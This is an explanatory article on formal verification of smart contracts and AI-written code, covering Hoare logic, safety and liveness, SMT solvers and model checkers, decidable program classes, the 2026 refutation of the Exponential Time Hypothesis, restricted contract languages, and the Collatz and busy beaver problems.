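# Formal verification of smart contracts and AI-written code: which programs can be proved correct and where proof fails

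## What a proof about a program says

Formal verification means proving that a program obeys a stated rule on every input, with a computer checking each step of the proof. The rule, called a specification, defines in a formal language what the program must or must never do. By 2017, when Bitcoin Magazine explained the idea to its readers, engineers were using it on transport and military code, cryptography and chips, but its cost limited it to uses where lives or large sums were at stake. Smart contracts, small programs that hold money on a blockchain, had by then become one of those uses.

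### Testing and proof

Most programmers test their code by running it on inputs they have chosen and comparing the results with what they expected. This finds many mistakes, but there are usually too many possible inputs to try them all. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) gave the example of a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

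Hardware has improved since. A machine that does a billion multiplications a second would get through Dijkstra's list in about seven months, and a thousand such machines would finish in an afternoon. But Ethereum's contracts work with 256-bit numbers, which makes 2^512 pairs, more than any hardware will ever be able to try. When a program has few possible inputs, though, trying every one of them is a proof, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out.

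Testers also overlook cases. The verification company Certora (2022) describes a token transfer that reads the sender's and receiver's balances, then writes the sender's balance minus the amount, then the receiver's balance plus the amount. This works when the sender and receiver are different people. But if Alice has 100 tokens and sends 30 to herself, the code reads 100 twice, writes 70, and then overwrites it with 130. Alice gains 30 tokens, and tests in which the sender and receiver always differ will miss the error.

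A proof works from the text of the program and leaves the input as a symbol, so "the receiver" includes the sender unless someone rules that out. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave such claims a notation, which people now write {P} C {Q}. C is a piece of code. P is the precondition, what one assumes before C runs, and Q is the postcondition, what must hold after it. A one-line example, where := means "store in":

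{x ≥ 0} y := x + 1 {y ≥ 1}

If x ≥ 0 before the assignment y := x + 1 runs, then y ≥ 1 afterwards. Hoare's rule for assignment proves this by working backwards. We replace y in the postcondition with the assigned expression, then check that the result follows from the precondition. Here y ≥ 1 becomes x + 1 ≥ 1, which simplifies to x ≥ 0, so one line of algebra covers every permitted value of x. If x = −5, y becomes −4, but the claim is still true because it only applies when x ≥ 0.

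That algebra assumed mathematical integers, but computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits. Hoare listed three things that may happen when a sum grows too large: the program never completes the operation, the result stays at the largest number, or it wraps round to zero. Only wrapping makes the triple in the example false, because y becomes 0 when x is the largest number the machine can hold. Adding a condition to P that x is below the maximum fixes this.

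Loops need another idea. Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction:

```
r := x
q := 0
while r ≥ y:
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

When the loop divides x = 17 by y = 5, the pair (r, q) goes through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3). Both r and q change on each round, but x = r + y × q stays true, so it is an invariant of the loop. When the loop stops, r is also smaller than y, so q is the quotient and r is the remainder, for any x and y.

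The precondition allows y = 0, in which case the loop subtracts nothing and runs forever. Hoare's proof is still valid because his triple describes only runs that finish. Such a result is called partial correctness. Total correctness also requires the program to finish, which here would need y > 0 in the precondition. A program can therefore be "proved correct" even if it doesn't always deliver an answer.

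### Safety and liveness

A whole program can also have an invariant, which is a statement that must be true in every state the program can reach. For a program that keeps accounts, a natural invariant is that the recorded balances never exceed the funds held. The usual proof shows that the invariant is true at the start and that each step keeps it true.

Invariants of this kind express safety, the requirement that nothing bad happens. Liveness is the requirement that something good eventually happens. Leslie Lamport introduced both terms to the study of programs in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), and Alpern and Schneider defined liveness formally in *Defining Liveness* (1985). A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. If an account is overdrawn, for example, one can print the steps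 that led to it. No finite run can violate a liveness property such as "a withdrawal eventually succeeds", because even after a thousand failures the next attempt might succeed.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property combines a safety part with a liveness part. Total correctness, for instance, is partial correctness (safety) plus termination (liveness). Proving safety requires an invariant, while proving liveness requires a quantity that cannot keep changing forever, such as the remainder r in the division program, which shrinks on each round as long as y is above zero.

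### Three families of tools

A model checker follows the transitions between a system's states, looking for a reachable state that breaks a given property. The user supplies a model of the program, usually simplified, and the property, often written in a temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" and "eventually". The checker does the rest automatically. The main difficulty is the number of states, since ten one-byte balances already have 2^80 combinations, about a million billion billion. Users therefore shrink the model or merge states that behave alike, and the result then holds for the real program only if the smaller model is faithful to it. If the checker runs out of time or memory before finding a violation, it has ruled out violations only in the states it reached.

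Automatic verifiers such as Dafny, Verus and the Certora Prover turn code and its specification into a formula that some values make true exactly when the program can violate the specification. An SMT solver, a program that handles formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data, then checks whether such values exist. For the one-line example, the formula is "x ≥ 0 and y = x + 1 and y < 1". No integers satisfy it, so the triple holds. If the arithmetic wrapped around, the solver would return the largest x, with y = 0, as a counterexample that the user can try out. The user writes the specification and often has to supply a loop invariant or a short summary that stands in for a complicated function. Some of this help weakens the result. For example, Certora's tool lets users limit how many times a loop runs, and a proof with a limit of three doesn't cover runs that need a fourth iteration.

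A solver may also answer "unknown", or run until the tool's time limit stops it. Either way there is no proof and no counterexample, so the code may be right or wrong, and a team that counts a timeout as a pass has no evidence for doing so. Certora names non-linear arithmetic, such as one unknown multiplied by another, as a common cause of these inconclusive results. Better solvers will make them less frequent but cannot eliminate them, because the general question is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case. The user can split the code into pieces, supply a stronger invariant or simplify the rule, but first has to guess what went wrong. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that the error messages from a failed automatic proof often do not show whether the fault is in the code, in an overly strict specification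 or in the method of proof.

In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, a person or an AI writes the proof, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. This method can prove statements that the automatic tools cannot, including statements about unlimited numbers of states. Writing the proofs takes a lot of work, though the amount is falling. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof that an AI wrote in four days, comparable to one that had taken several months by hand. The checker either accepts or rejects a finished proof. If nobody manages to finish one, the statement may still be true, much as it may be when a solver returns "unknown".

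### The trusted base

A proof depends on things it does not prove, called its trusted base: the checker, the model of the machine, the assumptions and the specification. If any of these is wrong, the program may fail despite the proof. In the wrapping example, the algebra was correct but the conclusion was false, because the proof used a wrong model of how the machine adds. Hoare wrote in 1969 that relying heavily on a program's results would require proving the program, its compiler and the hardware correct.

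Papers differ on what users of verified software must still trust. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes a future in which users need to trust only the specification and the proof checker. This assumes that the compiler has also been proved correct, and it leaves out the physical machine. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* includes the hardware and the physical environment, which is the safer reading. Verification makes the trusted base much smaller, but what remains deserves careful review, especially the specification. If the specification doesn't say that a transfer must not create tokens, a tool can prove that the program meets it even though the program gives Alice 30 extra tokens.

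### Smart contracts and the machine that runs them

A smart contract is a program that sits on a blockchain, holds assets and runs when someone sends it a transaction. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement. Much of the work on verified contracts began on the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum's *Introduction to smart contracts* gives the toy example of a cupcake machine, written in Solidity, a language for smart contracts. The contract's permanent data, called its storage, records an owner and the number of cupcakes at each address, starting with 100 in the machine. Anyone can call the purchase function, which checks that the buyer has sent at least one ether (Ethereum's currency) per cupcake and that the machine has enough cupcakes, then moves them to the buyer's account.

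Those two checks are preconditions that the code must enforce itself, because anyone can call it with any input. The contract also has a safety property: the cupcakes in all accounts add up to 100 plus whatever the owner has refilled. It fails on liveness, because no function sends ether out and the owner can never collect the takings. This flaw is harmless in a teaching example, but *Formal verification of smart contracts*, Ethereum's own guide to the subject, cites a real wallet, Parity, whose users could not withdraw what they had stored.

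A compiler translates Solidity into bytecode, a sequence of low-level instructions that the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) executes. The EVM is a simple computer with around 150 kinds of instruction, which work on a stack of 256-bit numbers (Dafny project blog, 2025). Ethereum's documentation page *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM)* describes the EVM as a mathematical function, Y(S, T) = S′, so an old state S and a set of transactions T always give the same new state S′. The stack and working memory disappear when a call ends, but storage remains. The contract's bytecode usually cannot change.

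Each instruction has a fee measured in gas, such as 3 units for putting a number on the stack or 22,100 for writing to a new storage slot. As *Gas and fees* explains, every transaction has a gas limit, and if the gas runs out partway, the EVM undoes the transaction's changes but the sender still pays. Every transaction therefore terminates, which is why Ethereum's guide calls the question of termination "arguably a moot point". That is fair for termination, but it does not settle liveness, because a withdrawal could run out of gas on every attempt and never pay out.

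Smart contracts were an early target for proof partly because they are small and run on a machine simple enough to describe in full. Ethereum limits a contract to 24 KB, while the Chrome browser has some 50 million lines of code. Bugs in contracts are also dangerous, because attackers can study the public bytecode, and a team that discovers a mistake after deployment usually cannot correct it or reverse the transactions. The losses can be large. Bitcoin Magazine put those from bugs in the Parity wallet at $180 million in 2017 alone.

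The push to formally verify smart contracts began in 2016. In a July talk, *Formal Verification of Smart Contracts*, Reitwiessner (2016) argued that tests catch only finitely many cases while an attacker can be anywhere. He pointed to The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum from which an attacker had just taken a large sum of money. The same year, Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2016) brought academic verification methods to Ethereum in a paper also titled *Formal Verification of Smart Contracts*. *In Formal Verification Push, Ethereum Seeks Smart Contract Certainty* (Rizzo, 2016) reports that by September several talks at Ethereum's developer conference dealt with the subject.

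Contracts are also harder to verify in some ways, because they call one another and depend on outside services for any fact about the world beyond the blockchain. The machine that runs them can also change while their bytecode stays the same. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) warns that the coming Glamsterdam upgrade will alter gas costs in ways that could affect a small number of contracts. The upgrade is due to reach a public test network on December 15, 2026 and has no date yet for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). A proof that relies on today's gas costs includes them in its trusted base.

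Someone who wants to verify a program must first ask whether a machine can check the property they care about, and whether anything short of running the program would reveal what it does. They then need a specification. An automatic tool can check a small contract against it, starting with one function at a time, then the rules that must hold after every transaction, and then the bytecode on the chain. Contracts that lost money despite these checks show which rules people forget to write. The same steps apply to ordinary software, where size is the main obstacle, and to programs whose code and proof both come from an AI. Finally, someone else has to read the claim "formally verified" and decide how much of it to believe.

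## Which classes of programs a machine can check

No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it obeys a given rule. Formal verification can work despite this result, which people often cite as a reason it cannot. Any one program may still have a proof, and for several large classes of programs a machine can find the answer on its own.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The result rests on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program M ever stops when it runs on an input x. It follows from Alan Turing's 1936 work that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose someone had written such a program, H. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program M and uses H to find out whether M stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if M stops, and stops if M loops forever. If we ran D on its own text, it would stop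 if and only if it looped forever. This is impossible, so H cannot exist.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result from stopping to any property of a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it produces for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can decide such a property for all programs.

The proof turns a checker for the property into a solution of the halting problem. Take the property "never outputs balances that add up to more than the balances it received". A program that loops forever has this property, because it outputs nothing. The faulty token transfer that gave Alice 30 extra tokens lacks it. For any M and x, we can write a new program B:

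```
B(y):
    run M on x and discard the result
    run the faulty transfer on y
```

If M never stops on x, B never reaches its second line and creates no tokens. If M does stop, B behaves just like the faulty transfer. So B has the property exactly when M runs forever on x. A tool that could check the property for every program would therefore solve the halting problem.

The same argument works for any other property. If a program that loops forever has the property, the second line of B should run a program that lacks it; otherwise, that line should run a program that has it. Checking B for the property would then reveal whether M stops.

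The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines. It also does not cover whether a program stops on a given input within 1,000 steps, which a tool can check by running the program for up to 1,000 steps.

### What the theorem leaves open

A tool that takes any program and always returns yes or no must be wrong about some of them. Designers therefore have to choose which limitation to accept. SMT solvers sometimes return "unknown" or fail to finish, while the type checkers in compilers reject some programs that would have worked. Other tools check only short runs and miss faults that appear only in longer ones. Designers can also avoid the problem by accepting only programs written in a restricted language.

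Particular programs can still be proved correct. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that no general method reveals what an arbitrary program computes, yet people usually understand a well-designed program, or at least know what it is supposed to do. Hoare's division loop, for example, plainly stops whenever y > 0, even though no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program stops. On a larger scale, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI, Claude, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Rice's theorem did not rule this out, because each proof concerned one library.

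The practitioner's guide *Your AI Just Wrote 500 Lines of Code* is mistaken in its advice to stop trying to prove a program whose specification is undecidable, because "undecidable" describes a question about infinitely many programs and a proof has to cover only one. Its advice to use pure functions, which depend only on their inputs and change nothing else, is sounder. A proof about a pure function need not consider what a database or another service might do while it runs. Programmers can also give each loop a counter that visibly decreases, and separate the code that moves money from the code that displays it.

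Some true statements about programs have no proof. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, a program that searches for a contradiction in them will run forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem this cannot be proved from those axioms. Such programs are rare in practice. A programmer normally has a reason to expect code to work, and a proof can start from that reason.

### Classes that a tool can decide

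In a function without loops that works on fixed-width numbers, such as a fee calculation on 64-bit amounts, each operation can be written as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates on single bits. A tool can therefore turn the search for a counterexample into one large formula whose variables are all true or false. Deciding whether any values make the formula true is the satisfiability problem, or SAT. The formula's size depends on the operations. Adding two 256-bit numbers takes 256 copies of a one-bit adder, but multiplying them in full starts with 256 × 256 = 65,536 products of single bits, which the circuit must then add up.

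A tool can also check a loop with a known bound as loop-free code. If the loop adds up at most ten balances, the tool writes out ten copies of its body. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a survey of the verifier of that name, describes how tools extend this to loops without a known bound by copying the body k times and looking for a violation within those k rounds. This is good at finding bugs that appear early, but it proves nothing about round k + 1. Raising k doesn't always help, because when y = 1 the division loop takes x rounds, which can be as many as 2^256 − 1 for 256-bit numbers.

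ESBMC can sometimes prove a property beyond the bound by using k-induction. It checks that the property holds in the first k states, then that any k consecutive states with the property lead to another state with it. Suppose a program starts with a = b = 1 and swaps a and b forever, and we want to show that a is never 0. The proof fails with k = 1, because a state with a = 1 and b = 0 satisfies the property but the next state doesn't. It works with k = 2, because two swaps restore the original values, so a in the next state equals a two states earlier, which was not 0. For many loops, though, no k is large enough, and someone has to supply an invariant.

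A model checker can check a finite-state system, such as a traffic-light controller, by following every transition from the starting state and marking the states it reaches. Eventually it finds no new states, and by then it has either found a bad one or shown that none is reachable. The method works even if the system runs forever. It also solves the halting problem for such systems, because a deterministic machine that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself from then on.

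No machine can check every program once programs have unbounded memory, even if that memory is only two counters. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky showed that a program with two counters can imitate any computer, if the counters have no upper limit and the program can add one, subtract one and test for zero. Rice's theorem therefore applies to these programs too.

Threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, can make the number of states enormous even when it is finite, because the checker must allow for every order in which their steps might happen. There are (nm)!/(m!)^n orders for n threads of m steps each, so three threads of ten steps have about 5.5 trillion. As Dantas and colleagues explain, ESBMC limits how often a run may switch between threads, so it misses any fault that needs more switches. If threads can also call functions recursively without limit, two threads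 that wait for each other's signals are enough to make the question undecidable.

The remaining class allows integers of any size but restricts what a program may do with them. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that an algorithm can decide whether any statement about integers is true if the statement uses only addition, comparison, the logical connectives, "for all" and "there exists". Multiplication by a fixed number is allowed because 3x is x + x + x. The algorithm removes the variables one at a time. For example, "there is an integer x with a < x and x < b" means the same as a + 1 < b, which no longer mentions x. Once all the variables are gone, the algorithm only has to compare known numbers. Many accounting rules fit this class, including the rule that a transfer of n between different accounts preserves the total: (a − n) + (b + n) = a + b.

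Multiplying one unknown by another breaks it. In 1900 David Hilbert asked, as the tenth of his list of problems, for a method to determine whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in integers. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that there is none, completing work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. Any such equation fits into a program without loops:

```
if x³ + y³ + z³ = 42: fail
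```

This program can fail, but nobody knew that until 2019, when Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a solution whose numbers have 17 digits each. No tool can determine, for every program of this form, whether it can fail. If the numbers have a fixed width, the question is decidable because there are finitely many inputs, though it may still be very hard to answer.

| Class | What a tool decides | Worst-case cost | Example program | What breaks it |
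|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free code on fixed-width numbers | Whether any input violates the rule | That of SAT: no known method is fast on every formula | A fee calculation on 64-bit amounts | Multiplication of unbounded integers |
| Loops with a known bound | The same, after copying out the loop | That of SAT, on a formula that grows with the number of rounds | Adding up at most ten balances | Loops without a bound |
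| Finite-state systems | Whether a bad state is reachable | Grows with the number of states, which can double with each added bit | A traffic-light controller | Unbounded memory; in practice, many threads |
| Linear integer arithmetic (Presburger) | Whether a statement is true | At least doubly exponential with "for all" and "there exists"; that of SAT without them | A transfer between two accounts of any size | Multiplying two unknowns; unbounded loops |

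### Decidable and feasible

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the right answer, even if that takes longer than the age of the universe. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every algorithm for deciding Presburger arithmetic needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n, for a fixed c > 0. If c were 1, a statement of ten symbols could take 2^1024 steps, a number with 309 digits.

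Every physical computer has finite memory, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to programs on real machines. In practice this makes little difference, because an Ethereum contract, for example, has too many possible states for any machine to enumerate. One 256-bit word of its storage has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. Ten words have 2^2560 possible combinations of values, or about 10^770, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A contract can address 2^256 such words.

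The number of states, however, is a poor guide to difficulty. A solver can prove that a transfer preserves the total by cancelling the −n against the +n, whatever the balances are, so it hardly matters whether the numbers have 8 bits or 256. But a single line that checks whether p × q = N, with p and q both above 1, can be too hard for any solver. Finding such p and q means factoring N, and RSA encryption depends on that being hard when N is large.

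### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

Because many checks end as SAT problems, the worst-case time needed to solve SAT limits what automatic tools can guarantee. Theorists usually study 3-SAT, where a formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins at most three variables or their negations with "or", as in "a or b or not c". With n variables, there are 2^n assignments to try. Cook (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that if clauses have at most two variables, the time needed grows only as a fixed power of the formula's size; no one has found a method that achieves this for clauses with three.

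Researchers found algorithms faster than exhaustive search. By August 2026 the record for 3-SAT was about 1.307^n steps, according to the problem page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. With 100 variables that is roughly 4 × 10^11 steps, compared with 10^30 for trying every assignment. But the time was still exponential, and most theorists expected it to stay so. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi stated this expectation in 1999 as the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

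In October 2026, AI systems at two companies refuted the exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI announced its proof on October 26. Anthropic followed a day later with *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Both results have proofs in Lean. In 2^o(n), the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives OpenAI's exponent as a constant times n × log log n / √(log n).

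That exponent falls behind n extremely slowly. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would equal n at 65,536 variables and still be half of n at 2^256 variables. It would beat the old record only from about 2^560 variables on. OpenAI's algorithm as written is even less practical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm's best version just runs exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer's memory could hold a larger input.

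Solvers in use therefore run as they did before. Most of them rely on conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which guesses a value for one variable at a time and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that excludes the combination of guesses responsible, then backs up. For example, if setting both a and b to true leads to a contradiction, the solver adds "not a or not b" and never tries that pair again. CDCL can take exponential time, but it is often fast on formulas that arise in practice. When asked whether some version of the new algorithm might help in practice, Fortnow answered in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it "will never beat" CDCL.

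The new bound also has limited use for verification because it depends on the number of variables in the formula. The usual translation from code adds a variable for each gate, so a function with 256 input bits may produce a formula with 100,000 variables. An algorithm that is subexponential in the number of variables can then still be slower than trying all 2^256 inputs. Fortnow notes that, for a similar reason, the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem.

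The theory has changed. Researchers had derived many lower bounds from ETH, such as the claim that finding k mutually connected points in a network of n points takes roughly n^k time. Those claims may still be true, but they now need another argument. P versus NP, the question of whether SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, remains open.

In contract verification, multiplication and division often make solvers time out. Fortnow's claim in Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that people rarely meet a problem they cannot solve unless they go looking for one is therefore too optimistic for contracts, though it may be true of satisfiability in general.

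### What gas settles

Every Ethereum transaction ends because its gas is limited, whereas most programs have no such guarantee. Since December 2025, Ethereum has capped a single transaction at 2^24 (about 16.8 million) units of gas. A loop that writes to a new storage slot on each iteration uses at least 22,100 units each time, so it can run fewer than 760 times. A tool could cover every possible run by making that many copies of the loop's body, although the resulting formula might be too large to solve.

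Gas does not limit the number of transactions a contract can receive. Over its lifetime, a contract is an endless loop that waits for a call, executes it and waits again, keeping its storage between calls. For example, a contract might add one to a counter on every call and pay all its funds to the caller when the counter reaches a million. Each call uses little gas. A tool that checks every sequence of up to 999,999 calls will find nothing wrong, but the millionth call will empty the contract. Ruling this out requires an invariant that holds after any number of calls.

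### Languages restricted on purpose

Some language designers remove the features that make programs hard to check. The Linux kernel does this for eBPF programs, which users load into the kernel to filter network traffic or measure performance, and which could crash the whole machine if faulty. Before a program runs, the kernel's checker follows the possible paths through it, tracking the range of values each register may hold. It rejects the program if it might read memory it shouldn't or fail to stop. Until 2019 the checker rejected all loops. It now accepts loops it can follow to their end, but rejects the program if it has to follow more than a million instructions.

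The checker rejects some safe programs because its estimate of a value is too rough, and the programmer then has to add a redundant test or rearrange the code until it passes. It checks only that a program is safe to run, so it will accept a filter that blocks the wrong traffic. Safety also depends on the checker itself being correct. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul found that it miscalculated the ranges of some 32-bit values, and he used the mistake to take full control of a machine.

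Clarity, the contract language of the Stacks blockchain, has no recursion and no open-ended loops. A contract can repeat an operation only over a list, and every list has a declared maximum length. Tools can therefore calculate beforehand an upper limit on the resources a call will use. But the author must choose the maximum lengths in advance, and a payout to more recipients than a list allows must be split over several calls. Clarity's designers describe the language as decidable, which is true for a single call. As with gas, this does not establish what a long series of calls might do.

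Simplicity, which Russell O'Connor designed for Bitcoin-like blockchains, goes further by excluding loops and recursion and allowing only data types with finitely many values. Any function from one finite type to another can still be written in Simplicity, but repeating a calculation is inconvenient because the program has to contain nested copies of the same step. Most people therefore write in a friendlier language that a compiler translates into Simplicity. O'Connor defined the meaning of each construct in Rocq so that users can prove things about their programs. A tool can also work out limits on a program's time and memory use without running it.

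Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing access rules, such as "members of the finance team may read invoices". It has no loops or user-defined functions, and its text patterns allow wildcards but not regular expressions. Every policy therefore translates into formulas that an SMT solver can in principle decide. A team that rewrites its policies can check whether the old and new versions allow exactly the same requests and, if they don't, get an example of a request on which they differ. If a rule needs a calculation that Cedar can't express, such as a customer's average spending over the past year, ordinary code has to do the calculation first and pass in the result. Cedar's analysis then covers how the policy uses the result, but not whether the result is correct.

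## Programs that can only be understood by running them

Outside such restricted languages, a program of a few lines can be very hard to predict. Stephen Wolfram called the extreme case computational irreducibility. He wrote in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that predicting an irreducible process takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". Hoare's division loop is reducible. The loop takes 333 billion rounds to divide 10^12 by 3, but long division gets the same answer by working through 13 digits.

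Irreducibility is different from undecidability, though the two are often confused. Undecidability applies to questions about infinitely many programs or inputs. The state of an irreducible process after a million steps is decidable, because anyone can run it for a million steps. Wolfram says undecidability arises in the limiting case, when someone asks for the final outcome after perhaps infinitely many steps.

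A program may also be hard to predict because its behaviour depends on mathematics that nobody has proved yet. For any single program, one of two trivial algorithms correctly answers whether it halts: "print yes" or "print no". The difficulty is finding out which one is correct, and a new theorem can settle that.

### The Collatz loop

The best-known example fits in three lines:

```
while n ≠ 1:
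    if n is even: n := n / 2
    otherwise:    n := 3n + 1
```

Starting from 7, the loop goes through 22, 11, 34, 17 and other numbers before reaching 1 after 16 rounds. Starting from 27, it takes 111 rounds and climbs as high as 9,232. The Collatz conjecture is that the loop ends for every positive whole number. The conjecture was still open in October 2026, when *At the Limits of Computability*, a Google DeepMind paper by Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), discussed programs that resemble this loop.

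Nobody has found a quantity that shrinks on every round, as the remainder does in Hoare's division loop; n rises and falls. ProofAtlas, a site for machine-checked mathematics, lists a partial result, a September 2026 proof by Lech Mazur that a fixed fraction of starting numbers reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) rounds, or about 145 rounds for a number near a million. But a programmer needs a proof that covers all starting numbers, since a single exception would make the loop hang.

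John Conway proved in 1972 that a generalization of the Collatz problem is undecidable. He considered rules that multiply n and add to it by amounts that depend on its remainder when divided by a fixed number, and showed that no algorithm can tell, for all such rules, whether a given starting number ever reaches 1. This leaves the Collatz conjecture open, because it concerns only one of these rules.

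Other facts about the loop are easy to prove. If n starts at 1 or more, it stays at 1 or more, and when the loop stops, n = 1. The triple {n ≥ 1} loop {n = 1} is therefore partially correct in Hoare's sense. Only total correctness remains unproved, because it also requires the loop to stop for every starting value. A programmer who needs that guarantee can add a counter that stops the loop after 10,000 rounds and reports a failure.

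### The five-state busy beaver

A Turing machine is a minimal computer with an endless tape of cells and a small number of internal states. At each step it reads the current cell, and a table determines what it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. It halts when the table has no entry for its current state and the symbol it has read. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how many steps a machine with n states and the symbols 0 and 1 can run on a tape of zeros before it halts. The maximum is 1 step for one state, 6 for two, 21 for three and 107 for four.

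In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The next year Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum. An online collaboration, bbchallenge, finished the proof on July 2, 2024, using the proof assistant Coq. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the proof works.

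There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state tables. The proof starts with an empty table, runs the machine until it reaches a missing entry, then tries every way of filling it, skipping machines that differ from earlier ones only in the names of their states. This leaves 181,385,789 machines. Each goes through a series of programs called deciders. A decider checks for certain kinds of behaviour and returns "halts", "never halts" or "unknown", and the unknown machines go to the next decider.

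Running a machine that halts is enough to prove that it halts. Some of the others repeat themselves, which a decider can detect. For most of the rest, the deciders look for a set of configurations (state, tape and position) that includes the starting one, contains no halting one, and has no step leading out of it. Staying inside such a set is called an inductive invariant because it can be proved one step at a time. For example, a machine might have only the rule "in state A, on reading 0, write 0, move right and stay in A". The set "state A, with zeros all along the tape" contains the starting configuration and no halting one, and no step leaves it, so the machine never halts. An improved version of a method that Georgi Georgiev published in 2003 found such sets for more than 99.87% of the machines that remained after the repeating ones were removed.

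None of the deciders could settle thirteen of the machines, so contributors had to write a separate proof for each. Skelet #1 eventually repeats itself, but only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, which would take about 10^35 years at a billion steps a second. Skelet #17 follows a disguised version of Gray code, a way of counting in which each number differs from the next in one bit. Its proof is almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

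The contributors wrote the enumeration and the deciders inside Coq, proved them correct, and then had Coq run them, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Someone who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file with the theorem and its definitions. Brady's four-state proof required more trust, because he examined the last machines in printouts and "determined to the author's satisfaction" that they would never stop.

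The result also gives a simple halting test, because any five-state machine still running after 47,176,870 steps on a tape of zeros will run forever. No such test is known for six states, where Dos Santos and colleagues count 1,094 unsettled machines as of August 2026. One of these, Antihydra, starts with x = 8 and repeatedly replaces x with 3x/2 if x is even or (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts if it has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers came up like coin tosses, the chance of that would be less than 1 in 10^224,000,000, by Blanchard and colleagues' figures. This is a strong reason to expect Antihydra to run forever, but it doesn't prove that it will.

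Antihydra has a shortcut, because each change in x covers many steps of the machine: 47 for the first, 111 for the second and 250 for the third. A thousand changes cover more than 10^350 steps. Its behaviour is therefore far from irreducible, yet nobody knows whether it halts. Dos Santos and colleagues used an AI system to find similar rules for eleven six-state machines that had no documented analysis. The system also proved in Lean that each machine halts exactly when its rules reach a halting case.

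### A machine tied to the Riemann hypothesis

A Turing machine can search for a counterexample to a conjecture and halt if it finds one, provided a finite calculation can confirm the counterexample. This doesn't work directly for the Collatz conjecture, because no finite run can confirm that a number grows forever. The three-state, ten-symbol machine in *Simulation of the Collatz 3x+1 function by Turing machines* (2014) therefore takes the starting number as input, and halts on every input if and only if the conjecture is true.

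The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, does have a suitable form. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, used an equivalent inequality that a machine can test for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/δ(n) − n²/2)² < 36n³

To compute δ(n), the machine finds the smallest positive integer divisible by every integer from 1 to j, for each j from 1 to n − 1, and multiplies the results. For n = 5 these numbers are 1, 2, 6 and 12, so δ(5) = 144. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/144 is about 5.55, and n²/2 is 12.5. The square of the difference is about 48, well below 36 × 125 = 4,500, so the machine goes on to n = 6. It halts only if the inequality fails for some n.

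Their machine had 5,372 states. Within weeks, Yuri Matiyasevich, Stefan O'Rear and Aaronson had one with 744, which Aaronson reported in his blog post *Three announcements*. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* lists a 120-state version from September 2026 and a 95-state version from Google DeepMind the following month.

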